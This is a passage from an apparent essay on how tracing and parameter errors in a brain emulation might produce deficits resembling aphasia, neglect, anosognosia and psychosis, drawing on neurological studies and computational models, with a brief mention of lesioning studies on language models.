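Neurologists have described many syndromes that follow damage to particular areas or pathways. These are the most relevant to a badly traced emulation:

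| Syndrome | What happens to the patient | Typical damage |
|---|---|---|
| Broca's aphasia | Speech is slow, effortful and short of grammatical words, but understanding is much better | Left frontal lobe |
| Wernicke's aphasia | Speech flows easily but contains wrong or invented words, and understanding is poor | Back of the left temporal lobe |
| Conduction aphasia | The patient speaks fluently and understands, but makes errors when repeating a sentence | Cortex or pathways between the two areas above |
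| Neglect | The patient ignores one side of space, usually the left, and may eat from only half of a plate | Right parietal lobe or its pathways to the frontal lobe |
| Face blindness | The patient can't recognise familiar faces but still knows people by their voices | Underside of the brain towards the back, on the right or both sides |
| Pure alexia | The patient can write but not read | Left visual cortex and the back of the corpus callosum |

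Pure alexia is a classic disconnection syndrome. The right visual cortex still processes the page, but the signal can't cross to the language areas on the left. The neurologist Norman Geschwind argued in *Disconnexion syndromes in animals and man* (1965) that many other deficits also arise because intact areas are disconnected from each other. In an emulation, losing a few slices through the back of the corpus callosum could have a similar effect if the left visual cortex was also badly traced.

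Conduction aphasia used to be the standard example of a disorder caused by a cut pathway, in this case the arcuate fasciculus. This bundle of axons curves from the temporal to the frontal lobe and would be among the first to disappear in the length example. Later studies of patients suggest that the cause is often damage to the cortex where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, so an emulation without the bundle might have a different problem.

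The evidence for neglect is more direct. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues (2005) studied patients who were awake during brain surgery. When surgeons disrupted a pathway between the parietal and frontal lobes with an electric current for a few seconds, the patients marked the middle of a line too far to the right. This suggests that losing a pathway can cause at least a mild form of neglect even if the areas at both ends are intact.

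Face blindness is a less likely result of losing only long axons. Song and colleagues (2015) compared people who had been face-blind since childhood with people who recognise faces normally, and found that the groups differed in the short-range fibres near face-processing cortex but not in the long-range ones. A faulty block of tissue in that area would be a more plausible cause in an emulation.

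Tracing errors that depend on length would affect all the long pathways at once, so they would probably not cause any of these syndromes in isolation. Each small area might still work, but the emulation could have trouble naming what it saw, acting on what it heard or coordinating its two hands. If it also lost the axons from the motor cortex to the brainstem, it might be unable to speak or move at all. An isolated syndrome is more likely to come from a local fault, such as a damaged block or a cell type the software consistently mislabels.

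### Where the comparison with stroke fails

Merge errors create wiring that no stroke produces. If software joins a neuron in the visual cortex to one in the motor cortex, the merged cell has the inputs and outputs of both, so a flash of light might make a finger twitch. If it joins an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one and assigns the merged cell a single transmitter, some of the outputs excite cells they should inhibit, or the reverse. False connections can also create new feedback loops and raise the loop gain described earlier.

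Some medical conditions are comparable to false connections in an emulation. When a damaged facial nerve regrows, some of its fibres may reach the wrong muscles, so that smiling makes an eye close. Fibres that once served a salivary gland sometimes reach a tear gland instead, and the person weeps while eating. Some people are born with motor pathways that cross abnormally between the two sides of the nervous system, so when they move one hand, the other makes the same movement. In these conditions, whole bundles of fibres grow to a wrong but consistent target. Merge errors would instead be scattered through the brain and would join cells that happened to touch, so most might add only noise.

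The other big difference is time, since the symptoms neurologists describe often come from patients who have had weeks or years to recover. Mohr and colleagues (1978) found that a stroke confined to Broca's area usually causes a brief loss of speech that largely clears up, while lasting Broca's aphasia requires much more extensive damage. An emulation on its first test run would be more like a patient in the first minutes after a stroke, although without the swelling and dying tissue. Small faults might therefore cause severe symptoms that a living brain would soon recover from.

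Brain damage can cause fewer deficits when it happens slowly. Desmurget, Bonnetblanc and Duffau (2007) reviewed cases in which slow-growing tumours had invaded language or movement areas but the patients had few obvious deficits, because other areas had gradually taken over. The same loss from a sudden stroke would usually be disabling. An emulation with missing connections would have had no time to adjust. Surgeons cannot restore a broken pathway in a brain, but engineers could retrace it in the stored images and restore it in the emulation.

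### Damaging a network on purpose

Researchers can repeatedly inflict the same kind of damage on a computer model and observe the effects. In *Lesioning an attractor network*, Hinton and Shallice (1991) trained a small network to turn the letters of 40 short words into their meanings. The network learned to settle into a stable pattern of activity for each word, even if it started from a slightly wrong pattern. Hinton and Shallice then removed connections or units, or added noise to the connection strengths.

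The damaged network might read "cat" as "cot", which looks similar, or as "dog", which has a related meaning. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that can follow a stroke, make both kinds of error, and it had been unclear why the two occur together. In the model, damage at almost any stage produced both, because it shifted the boundaries between the stable patterns, so a word could settle into a neighbouring pattern.

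Scattered random errors in an emulation can therefore produce orderly mistakes that look like a known disorder, rather than gibberish, and the type of mistake may not reveal where the fault is. However, the network had a vocabulary of only 40 words and used hand-designed features to represent their meanings.

Alstott, Breakspear and colleagues (2009) studied damage at a much larger scale in *Modeling the Impact of Lesions in the Human Brain*. They used brain scans of five people to build a network of 998 patches of cortex, simulated its resting activity, then deleted groups of neighbouring patches. Damage along the midline of the brain, or near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, changed how activity was coordinated across both hemispheres. Damage to areas that handle basic sensation or movement had more local effects. The network stayed connected through many more deletions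 when the team removed patches at random than when they removed the best-connected ones first.

So an emulation's symptoms should depend heavily on where its errors are, and some effects would appear far from the fault. The model can't show which symptoms a person would have, because it produces no behaviour and each patch stands for millions of neurons.

Language models have behaviour that can be tested, but their structure is very different from a brain's. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025, *The LLM Language Network*) looked for units that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words, which is how neuroscientists locate language areas in people. Disabling a small share of these units badly impaired performance on language tests, while disabling the same number of random units did little harm.

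*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce specific aphasias. The researchers identified the parts of several models most closely linked to Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, disabled more and more of them, and scored the models with tasks from a standard clinical test. The models' language deteriorated in a more aphasia-like way than it did after random damage of the same size. This shows that a network trained on language can fail in these ways, but because the researchers chose the parts for their link to aphasia, it is little evidence of how often a tracing program's mistakes would happen to hit the right parts.

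### How much loss can a brain tolerate?

Living brains can lose many cells and connections before anyone notices. Gómez-Isla and colleagues (1996) counted neurons in the entorhinal cortex, the main gateway to the hippocampus, in people who had died with or without Alzheimer's disease. In those with the mildest detectable dementia, one layer had already lost about 60 percent of its neurons. Scheff and colleagues (2007) counted synapses in part of the hippocampus. Compared with people without cognitive problems, people with mild Alzheimer's disease had about 55 percent fewer synapses, and people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia, had 18 percent fewer.

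Even long pathways can be less essential than they look. Surgeons sometimes cut the entire corpus callosum to stop severe seizures from spreading. After recovering, most of these patients can hold a normal conversation and manage everyday life, and only special tests reveal the disconnection. For example, a patient may be unable to name an object held out of sight in the left hand, because the sensation reaches the right hemisphere and speech usually depends on the left.

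These cases are good evidence that an emulation could think without a nearly perfect connectome. They are weaker evidence that it would be free of symptoms, because Alzheimer's disease destroys connections over years, which gives the remaining ones time to compensate, and patients whose corpus callosum has been cut still have all the long pathways within each hemisphere.

The fly model is evidence that an emulation can tolerate missing synapses even without slow adaptation. Most of its predictions were right even though its map leaves out more than half of the synapses the software detected. One reason is that Shiu and colleagues tuned the strength constant to that map. If half the synapses are missing evenly throughout the brain, doubling the strength of the others restores the average input to each cell.

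An even loss also barely changes the balance between excitation and inhibition, since both shrink together. Broken long axons would upset that balance, because most long-range axons in the cortex are excitatory and most inhibitory ones are short. The neuron in the earlier example receives 100 units of excitation and 95 of inhibition. If it lost 20 units of excitation and no inhibition, its net input would be −15 and it would go silent. In practice, the imbalance would probably be smaller, because nearby inhibitory cells would also lose some excitation and fire less.

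Strengthening the remaining synapses is a risky way to compensate for an uneven loss. Suppose neurons in one area normally get 30 percent of their excitation from distant areas, and the map is missing all of those connections. Making the local synapses 43 percent stronger restores the total excitation but also raises the gain of every local excitatory loop. A loop with a gain of 0.6 would rise to 0.86 and amplify its input sevenfold instead of two and a half times. A loop with a gain of 0.7 would reach 1, and its activity would keep growing until something else limited it. The emulation might then have seizures.

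## Could an emulation be impaired and not know it?

Some people who lose the use of an arm after a stroke insist that the arm works normally. They believe this, and watching the arm fail to move may not change their minds. An emulation with a similar disorder could sincerely tell its builders that it felt fine.

The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the term anosognosia in 1914 for patients who were unaware that one side of their body was paralysed. Doctors now use it whenever brain damage leaves someone unaware of their own deficit.

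### What patients fail to notice

If an examiner asks a patient with a paralysed left arm to touch the examiner's hand with it, the patient may claim to have done so. The unawareness is often patchy. *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, 2010) describes patients who deny their paralysis but stay in bed, and others who admit it but try to walk. Some patients know that they can't move a leg but think they can move the arm on the same side.

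People with Anton syndrome deny that they are blind. Their eyes work, but they have lost the visual cortex at the back of the brain. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects but said she could see, and who made up descriptions of her surroundings. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke* (Ferreira, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a 61-year-old man who said he could see after an operation for a brain haemorrhage. He did not blink when something moved towards his eyes, and he described the objects in front of him wrongly.

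Confabulation is inventing an account without meaning to deceive anyone. Patients with anosognosia often confabulate when someone points out their paralysis. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, they typically blame an ailment they have or once had, so the explanation can sound credible. A damaged emulation of the diarist described earlier might confabulate a childhood memory, as the language model would.

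Many people with Wernicke's aphasia also fail to notice that their speech makes no sense, probably in part because people check their own speech by understanding it, and the aphasia impairs their understanding.

### How often anosognosia follows a stroke

Vocat, Staub and colleagues (2010), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia*, followed 58 patients with a weak or paralysed left arm after a right-hemisphere stroke. Three days after the stroke, 32 percent were unaware of the impairment. The figure fell to 18 percent after a week and 5 percent after six months.

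*The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) reports other estimates ranging from 15 to 54 percent. Timing explains part of the range, since a study that begins a month after the stroke misses most cases. Awareness can also come and go within minutes. Researchers also use different cutoffs. On the usual scale, patients score 0 if they mention the paralysis unprompted, 1 if they mention it when asked about their limbs, 2 if they admit it only after a demonstration, and 3 if they never admit it. Studies that count only scores of 2 and 3 find fewer cases than those that also count 1.

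Interviews can also miss anosognosia in patients who have trouble with language, which is common after damage to the left hemisphere. When researchers instead showed 33 such patients drawings of actions and asked how well they could perform them, 40 percent had signs of anosognosia.

These figures cover people with one kind of deficit from one kind of injury, so they are not estimates of how many faulty emulations would be unaware of their faults.

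### Mistaking an intention for a movement

One family of explanations starts with how people normally know that they have moved. When someone decides to lift an arm, the motor system sends a command to the muscles and a copy to an internal predictor, which estimates how the movement should feel and look. A comparator then compares the prediction with the sensory feedback. The feeling of having moved comes mainly from the prediction, and the feedback corrects it only if the mismatch is large enough.

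The chain could break in several places. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients form no intention to move, so they predict nothing and detect no mismatch. Chris Frith and colleagues suggested that patients do predict a movement but get no usable feedback to contradict it. Anna Berti and colleagues think the comparator is damaged.

In *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008) tested eight people with a paralysed left arm, four of whom had anosognosia. They showed the patients a realistic rubber hand, which the patients took for their own. Sometimes they asked a patient to move the hand, and sometimes they said that an experimenter would move it. They then asked whether it had moved. When the hand had stayed still, the patients with anosognosia were more likely than the others to say that it had moved, but only if they had intended to move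 it themselves. When they expected an experimenter to move it, they correctly said that it hadn't moved.

The result is hard to reconcile with Heilman's proposal, because the false reports depended on an intention. It also shows that these patients could see a motionless hand, so inattention to the left side can't be the whole explanation. But eight patients is a very small sample. A faulty comparator also doesn't explain why someone who has repeatedly fallen out of bed still expects to be able to walk.

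### Failing to learn from failure

Other researchers think patients can notice a failure but can't use it to revise what they believe about themselves. In *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021) asked 26 stroke patients, 11 of them with anosognosia, to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could do tasks that need two hands, such as putting on gloves. The patients then tried a task, failed, rated the attempt, and said how well they could do it now.

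Most of the patients with anosognosia admitted that the attempt had gone badly. Their new predictions mostly stayed low if the objects had been on their right, but most raised their ratings again if the objects had been on their left, the side many of them tended to ignore.

The team modelled this with a standard formula for learning:

$$\text{new belief} = \text{old belief} + w\,(\text{observed result} - \text{old belief}).$$

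Here $w$ is the weight the patient gives to the evidence. Someone who starts with a rating of 8 and then scores the attempt at 0 should drop to 0 if $w$ is 1, but only to 6.4 if $w$ is 0.2. Kirsch and colleagues estimated $w$ either from the patients' stated confidence or from how badly they neglected their left side. For tasks on the left, the neglect scores predicted the new beliefs better than confidence did. With only 11 patients this is weak evidence, but it suggests that asking an emulation how sure it is would not reveal how well it learns from its mistakes.

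### Two faults at once

*Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions* (Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart, 2005) treats the denial of paralysis as a delusion. In two-factor theories, one impairment makes the false belief tempting and another prevents the patient from rejecting it. A patient who can't feel their arm might have no immediate sign that it isn't moving. But someone with no other impairment would soon work out the truth from what they saw and what the doctors told them, so a patient who still denies the paralysis must have a second impairment.

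The best evidence for the second impairment comes from a task unrelated to movement. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, gave people a series of clues to a word and asked for a guess after each one. Patients with anosognosia were too confident when the clues were still vague, and they often kept a guess even after the next clue contradicted it. General problems with reasoning or memory did not account for this, and every patient found the answer after the last clue.

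The earlier study of 58 patients tested whether having more than one deficit makes anosognosia more likely. Anosognosia was more common in patients who had both lost their sense of the arm's position and neglected the left side than in patients with one or neither of these problems. This supports the idea that several impairments combine, but it supports the two-factor theory less directly, because both problems mainly deprive patients of evidence.

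### The networks involved

Brain imaging also suggests that more than one system has to fail. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, compared 95 patients who had anosognosia with 79 who were paralysed but aware of it. They estimated from the position of each injury which long pathways it had probably cut. Anosognosia was linked to damage in three networks: one that helps plan and monitor movement, one that directs attention to important events, and part of the limbic system, involved in emotion and memory. Damage to all three predicted anosognosia better than damage to any one. Monai, Bernocchi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Network Disconnection in Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, used a similar method and also pointed to several long-range pathways.

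Kletenik and colleagues (2023), in *Network Localization of Awareness in Visual and Motor Anosognosia*, looked for a brain network common to unawareness of blindness and unawareness of weakness. They studied 267 brain injuries that had caused blindness or weakness, with or without awareness of it, and used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with each injured spot. The shared network centred on the hippocampus and the precuneus, which Medical Xpress (2023) describes as associated with memory. Because the scans came from healthy people, they are only indirect evidence of what had changed in the patients.

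Tracing errors would probably break long axons first. An emulation might therefore lose the long pathways it needs to notice a fault, while the local circuits that produce fluent speech still worked.

### How much is "I feel fine" worth?

An emulation would notice some faults. Disorders of the nerves outside the brain can also paralyse people, but they almost never cause anosognosia, presumably because people with intact brains soon work out what is wrong. An accurate emulation in a badly connected virtual body would therefore probably report the problem. A fault in the brain model is more worrying if it damages both an ability and the system that monitors that ability. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou cite evidence that the circuits that control a function may also monitor it, in which case a single fault would often damage both.

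Suppose one emulation in five has a certain fault, and every healthy emulation says it feels fine. If 32 percent of the faulty ones also say so, an emulation that reports feeling fine has a 7 percent chance of having the fault. If 90 percent of the faulty ones say so, the chance is 18 percent, only slightly lower than the 20 percent chance before the emulation gave its report.

An emulation that accurately reports one fault may still be unaware of others. In the study of 58 patients, awareness of paralysis was unrelated to awareness of neglect or to how well patients predicted their performance in other tasks. An emulation might correctly report blurred vision without knowing that it had lost half its vocabulary.

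Tuning the emulation could make its reports even less reliable. Suppose it says that it can't feel its left hand, and the team tries 1,000 changes to its parameters. If 10 of them restore the feeling and 30 stop the emulation from noticing or mentioning the loss, then 30 of the 40 changes that end the complaint leave the hand numb. Nobody knows the real proportions, but silencing a complaint may be easier than fixing its cause. To complain, the emulation must detect the problem, believe it, put it into words and say them, and a failure at any of these steps would prevent the complaint.

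Repeated questioning causes a related problem in hospitals. Beccherle and colleagues warn that patients who go through the same interview several times may learn the expected answers and appear to have recovered. A team could prevent this in an emulation by restarting it without memory of earlier interviews. Restarting would not solve the tuning problem, since the team would still be choosing parameters that produce the right answers.

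A cheerful emulation may still be impaired. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe a patient with severe anosognosia who regained awareness suddenly and permanently after watching a video of herself failing to use her left arm. Her mood also became much worse, which was the only other change her doctors observed. Showing an emulation recordings of its failures would be easy and might help, but a successful repair could make it unhappier and more likely to complain.

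### Could experience fade while the reports stay the same?

Patients with anosognosia are wrong about what they can do, and those with Anton syndrome are probably wrong about what they experience. Philosophers have asked whether a copied brain could be wrong about its qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as how red looks or how a headache feels, even if it worked perfectly. David Chalmers argues in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) that it almost certainly could not.

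Suppose a silicon copy of a brain could behave exactly like the original and feel nothing. Surgeons could then turn a person into this copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds to every input just as the neuron did. The person's behaviour would never change. Since they would have experiences at the beginning and none at the end, their experience would have to either vanish suddenly or fade.

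Chalmers considers sudden disappearance very unlikely, because it would mean that replacing a single neuron could wipe out a rich field of experience. If experience fades, there must be someone halfway through the process, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red uniforms but sees only a faint pink, and he complains of a throbbing headache but feels only a twinge. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about what he experiences and has no way of finding out. Chalmers thinks it far more plausible that experience would not fade at all, and that the finished copy would be as conscious as the original.

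The philosopher John Searle imagined instead that the person realises they are going blind but hears their own voice say they see a red object. Chalmers replies that this realisation would be a new belief, which nothing in the brain could hold because every part is still doing exactly what it did before.

Chalmers accepts that this is an argument from plausibility. It assumes that conscious, rational beings are generally right about their own experience, and the evidence for that comes from creatures with brains made of neurons. Someone who thinks neurons are essential to consciousness could deny that the same is true of silicon systems.

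The argument also depends on exact functional equivalence. Joe's mistake is strange because nothing about the way Joe works has changed. If the chips behaved even slightly differently from the neurons, that difference might explain the mistake. An emulation with missing axons or miscalibrated synapses is not functionally equivalent to the original brain, so the argument can't show that its reports about its experience are accurate.

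Chalmers considers the objection that people who deny their blindness really are wrong about their experience, and answers that they are "no longer" fully rational systems. That reply works because the patients have damaged brains and Joe, by definition, does not. Anosognosia therefore doesn't refute the argument, but it does show how an imperfect copy could be impaired without knowing it. The patients in the riddle study had no general reasoning problem that could explain their errors, so a test team couldn't assume that an emulation was free of such damage just because it seemed sensible in conversation.

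An imperfect copy could also be in something like the position Searle described, knowing that it is blind but unable to say so. Its circuits have changed, so it could hold beliefs that the original did not. The team would then need tests for awareness that don't rely on the emulation's reports.

### Checks that do not rely on insight

The most direct check is to compare the emulation's performance with the original's. Before the scan, the person could take tests of vision, language, memory and reasoning several times to show how much their scores normally vary. The emulation would then take equivalent tests. On 40 independent tests, even a perfect copy would score outside the original's normal 95 percent range about twice by chance, so the team would have to repeat any test with an out-of-range score. They would also find only the kinds of fault they had thought to test for.

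People who knew the original could notice changes that no test covers. Clinicians already make a similar check with the VATA-M questionnaire, in which the patient and a carer separately rate how well the patient can do 12 everyday tasks that need both hands or both legs. A large gap between their ratings indicates anosognosia. Extra questions with obvious answers, including some about impossible actions, identify patients whose ratings are unreliable. Relatives of an emulated person could similarly add events that never happened to a list of real memories. An emulation that described the false events in detail would probably be confabulating. Healthy people sometimes do this too, so the original should have taken the same kind of test for comparison. Relatives may also be poor judges if they badly want the emulation to be the person they lost.

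Forced-choice tasks replace "Can you see this?" with a question that has a right answer, such as whether a shape is a circle or a square. The emulation must choose every time, even if it thinks it is guessing. Over 100 trials, guessing would produce 60 or more correct answers only about 3 percent of the time. An emulation that said it could see perfectly but got 52 right would resemble a patient with Anton syndrome. One that said it was blind but got 90 right would be processing the image without reporting that it saw anything. A score of 10 would also show that it was processing the image, because guessing would almost never produce so many wrong answers.

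## Could parameter errors cause hallucinations and delusions?

A hallucination is a perception with no outside cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a state marked by hallucinations, delusions or both.

Most people with schizophrenia have no obvious brain lesion, so researchers have looked for faults in how brain circuits weigh and combine information. In their computer models, changing one or two parameters can produce something like a hallucination or a delusion. An emulation's builders could get the corresponding parameters wrong, but most small errors would do little unless something amplified them.

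### Perception as a weighted guess

Many neuroscientists think that the brain perceives by combining what the senses report with what it already expects. The expectation is the prior, and the weight that the brain gives to an expectation or a signal is its precision. In the simplest version, the result is a weighted average:

$$\text{perceived strength} = \frac{\pi_p\,\mu + \pi_s\,x}{\pi_p + \pi_s}.$$

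Here $\mu$ is the strength the listener expects, $x$ is the strength the senses report, and $\pi_p$ and $\pi_s$ are the precisions of the prior and the senses. Suppose a listener expects a tone of strength 1, but there is no tone, so $x$ is 0:

| Prior precision | Sensory precision | Perceived strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3.2 (20 percent too low) | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

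In the last row, the listener hears an absent tone almost as strongly as a real one. This happens only when sensory precision is 16 times too low. An error of 20 percent makes hardly any difference.

Only the ratio of the two precisions matters, so making the prior 16 times too precise would have the same effect. *Active Inference and Auditory Hallucinations* (2018) applies this to hearing voices. A person might hear a voice because they are too confident that someone will speak, or because they give too little weight to the silence.

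### How large a precision error has to be

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain might do this calculation. Higher areas of the cortex send predictions to lower areas, which send back prediction errors, the differences between the predictions and the input. *The Computational Anatomy of Psychosis* (Adams, Stephan and colleagues, 2013) proposes that precision depends on how strongly certain cortical cells respond when they signal these errors. If so, an emulation in which those cells were too excitable or not excitable enough would give its evidence the wrong weight.

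The team simulated a listener recognising birdsong, then removed the song's last three chirps. With normal settings, the listener briefly perceived a chirp at too low a pitch when the first missing one was due. When the team greatly reduced precision at the higher level, the listener missed a real chirp and reacted less to the silence, because every sound had become mildly surprising. When they also reduced sensory precision, the listener perceived a disordered song that continued after the real one ended.

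Adams and colleagues give precision as a logarithm. If it is a natural logarithm, as is usual in this field, these changes cut sensory precision about 55-fold and higher-level precision about a millionfold.

In another simulation, a much smaller error disturbed eye movements. The simulated eyes followed a target that swung from side to side and passed behind a screen. Reducing higher-level precision by about 22 percent made the eyes lag further behind while the target was hidden, but they still tracked it normally when it was visible. People with schizophrenia and some of their healthy relatives have a similar problem. The two simulations use different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a moderately inaccurate emulation might have odd eye movements without hallucinating.

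### Counting the same evidence more than once

Feedback could make a smaller error matter. Most long-range connections in the brain are excitatory, and they run up and down the hierarchy of cortical areas, so an expectation can travel down to a sensory area and come back up looking like new evidence. A sensory signal can also return from a higher area looking like prior knowledge. Inhibition normally cancels these returning signals. *Circular inferences in schizophrenia* (Jardri and Denève, 2013) proposed that when inhibition is too weak, the brain counts the same information repeatedly.

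Overcounting can grow quickly as inhibition weakens. Suppose a faint noise makes the odds 2 to 1 that somebody spoke. Without inhibition, each trip round the loop would double the signal, but inhibition normally cancels the whole echo. If inhibition is 20 percent too weak, the loop gain is 0.4, and by the loop gain formula the brain counts the noise 1.7 times, which raises the odds to about 3 to 1. If inhibition is 40 percent too weak, the gain is 0.8, the brain counts the noise five times, and the odds rise to 32 to 1.

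*Experimental evidence for circular inference in schizophrenia* (Jardri, Duverne and colleagues, 2017) tested the idea on 25 people with schizophrenia and 25 without. Participants first saw two baskets, whose sizes showed how much a fisherman preferred each of two lakes. They then saw the proportions of red and black fish in each lake, judged which lake a red fish had come from, and rated their confidence. The basket sizes served as the prior and the fish proportions as the sensory evidence.

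Many participants' confidence rose more steeply with the evidence than it would have if they had counted each piece of evidence once. A model with echoes fitted the answers of both patients and healthy participants better than one in which people merely gave the wrong weight to the baskets or the fish, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Patients overcounted the baskets no more than healthy people did, but they overcounted the fish much more, and those who overcounted the fish most had the most severe hallucinations and delusions.

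The task tests deliberate reasoning about fish, so it is only indirect evidence about hearing voices. The team also did not measure inhibition. *No increased circular inference in adults with high levels of autistic traits* (2021) reports a similar experiment in which the echo model again fitted best, but autistic participants overcounted no more than others. Some overcounting therefore seems normal, and an emulation that overcounts would not necessarily be ill.

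### A 3 percent error that blurs memory

In one model of working memory (the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds), a very small error affecting NMDA receptors is enough to cause problems. These receptors let a neuron respond to glutamate, the main excitatory transmitter in the human brain.

In *Linking Microcircuit Dysfunction to Cognitive Impairment*, Murray, Anticevic and colleagues simulated 2,048 excitatory and 512 inhibitory neurons. Each excitatory neuron responds most strongly to one direction around a circle. A brief cue makes a group of neurons with similar preferred directions fire, and they keep one another firing after the cue ends. This activity is the memory, and inhibition stops it from spreading.

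The team then weakened the NMDA receptors on the inhibitory cells by 3.25 percent. The active group became wider, and the remembered direction drifted more quickly. It also shifted towards distractions roughly 75 to 120 degrees away, which the normal network had ignored. When the team weakened the receptors on both the excitatory and inhibitory cells in the right proportion, the active group's width did not change. This is another example of the danger of errors that affect excitation and inhibition differently.

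With a larger imbalance, a memory appeared at a random place without any cue. This local form of runaway firing resembles a hallucination in that the network represents something that never happened. Murray and colleagues think their model is probably too sensitive, because NMDA receptors carry all the excitation between its neurons and one small circuit has to both sustain a memory and represent its content.

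They tested the model's main prediction with ketamine, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors and can briefly cause psychosis-like symptoms in healthy people. Volunteers remembered two or four locations for 16 seconds, then judged whether a new mark was in one of them. On ketamine, they more often accepted marks that were close to a remembered location but not in it. Their errors didn't increase for distant marks or for marks that were in a remembered location. A wider group of active neurons should cause this pattern, but the result concerns memory and doesn't show how ketamine produces hallucinations.

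Other evidence fits Murray's model less well. In anti-NMDA receptor encephalitis, the immune system attacks NMDA receptors, and previously healthy people often become psychotic within weeks. *Reduced serial dependence suggests deficits in synaptic potentiation in anti-NMDAR encephalitis* compares these patients with people who have schizophrenia. Both groups remembered locations as precisely as healthy people, although the model would predict less precise memories. However, earlier trials influenced their memories much less. Changing the balance of excitation in a simulated circuit could not reproduce this, but weakening a slower, NMDA-dependent form of synaptic memory could.

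The important receptors may not be on inhibitory cells either. Kilonzo, van der Veen and colleagues (2021), in *Delayed-matching-to-position working memory in mice*, found that the receptors on excitatory cells matter for at least one kind of working memory.

Since scans barely show receptors, an emulation's builders could easily make this kind of error. If they gave every cell type the same density of NMDA receptors, they would probably be wrong by more than 3 percent, and by different amounts for excitatory and inhibitory cells. They might also hide the mistake by adjusting other parameters. Murray and colleagues could undo the damage in their model by reducing glutamate release or strengthening inhibition, without correcting the receptors.

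### When ordinary events seem important

Delusions may grow from a small error repeated many times. In *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience*, Kapur (2003) describes how dopamine makes some events seem worth attention. Kapur suggests that in psychosis the brain releases dopamine at the wrong moments, so a stranger's glance or a newspaper headline seems full of meaning. The person looks for an explanation, and that explanation becomes the delusion. Its content depends on the person's life and culture, so a patient in Toronto might blame the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

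Adams and colleagues illustrate a similar process with an oversensitive warning light in a car. A mechanic finds nothing wrong, but the light keeps flashing, so the driver begins to suspect the mechanic and then the guidebook that recommended the garage. Each step is reasonable for someone who trusts the light, but an onlooker who hasn't seen the warning light would think the driver slightly paranoid.

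Suppose someone initially puts the odds of being followed at 1,000 to 1 against. Passing strangers should not change these odds, but a fault makes each one count as very slight evidence, multiplying the odds in favour by 1.1. One such error would be harmless, but after 73 strangers the odds are about even, and after 100 they are 14 to 1 in favour.

Kapur's account fits the slow start of most psychotic illness. Patients often spend days to years feeling that something around them has changed before a delusion forms. A single dose of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, rarely causes psychosis in people who have never been psychotic, but repeated use can. Brain scans show that people with schizophrenia make and release more dopamine when they are psychotic. Nearly all antipsychotic drugs block dopamine receptors within days, but symptoms fade more slowly. At first, patients often still believe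 a delusion but say it "doesn't bother me as much".

An emulation with this fault might seem only alert or uneasy in a short test run. If it later formed a delusion, correcting its dopamine would not necessarily remove the belief, because the emulation would have learned it. But engineers could correct the fault in a copy saved before the delusion formed.

Kapur's explanation of hallucinations is less developed. It attributes them to memories and inner thoughts that acquire too much importance, but doesn't specify the calculation that goes wrong. Buck, Iigaya and Horga (2025), in *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, tried to make such theories precise. They simulated a listener deciding whether a signal is present, and looked for changes that would make the listener both more inclined to report signals and more confident when wrong. People prone to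 hallucinations show both tendencies.

In one version of the dopamine theory, the listener learns more from unexpectedly good outcomes than from unexpectedly bad ones. In simulations, this made the listener more confident in false reports but not more inclined to report a signal. Another version, in which rewards speed up learning about the signal itself, increased both the confidence and the inclination. The simulations therefore count against the first version but do not rule out others.

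### Teaching people to hear a tone

The best-known experimental evidence that expectations can cause hallucinations comes from a method dating from the 1940s. Powers, Mathys and Corlett (2017), in *Pavlovian conditioning–induced hallucinations result from overweighting of perceptual priors*, showed people a checkerboard while playing a tone they could barely hear. Over 360 trials, the checkerboard appeared every time, but the tone was fainter or absent more and more often. When participants reported a tone that wasn't there, the team called it a conditioned hallucination.

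The 59 participants belonged to four groups: people with a psychotic illness who heard voices, people with a psychotic illness who did not, people who heard voices every day but had no diagnosed illness, and people with neither voices nor an illness. All the groups had some conditioned hallucinations, but the people who heard voices had more of them and were more confident about them, whether or not they had an illness.

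Powers and colleagues fitted a model to the answers and found that people who heard voices gave more weight to expectation, compared with sound, than the other participants did. Brain areas that responded to real tones were also more active when participants reported an absent tone than when they correctly reported silence. This suggests that they heard something and were not just guessing, although brain activity can't show for certain what they experienced.

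*Variables influencing conditioning-evoked hallucinations* (2022) reports that people at high risk of psychosis have stronger conditioned hallucinations too, but notes that other explanations are possible. *Individual threat-relevance accelerates belief-updating in conditioned hallucinations* (2026), which describes a more recent version of the experiment, reports that beliefs changed faster when the material was personally threatening. An emulation's tendency to hallucinate might therefore depend on what it fears, which a test with neutral tones would miss.

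The group who heard voices without being ill matters for deciding what counts as a symptom. Hearing an absent voice is an error of perception, but it need not cause distress or impairment. If the original person heard voices and lived well with them, an emulation that heard none would be a less accurate copy than one that heard them too.

### Are expectations too strong or too weak?

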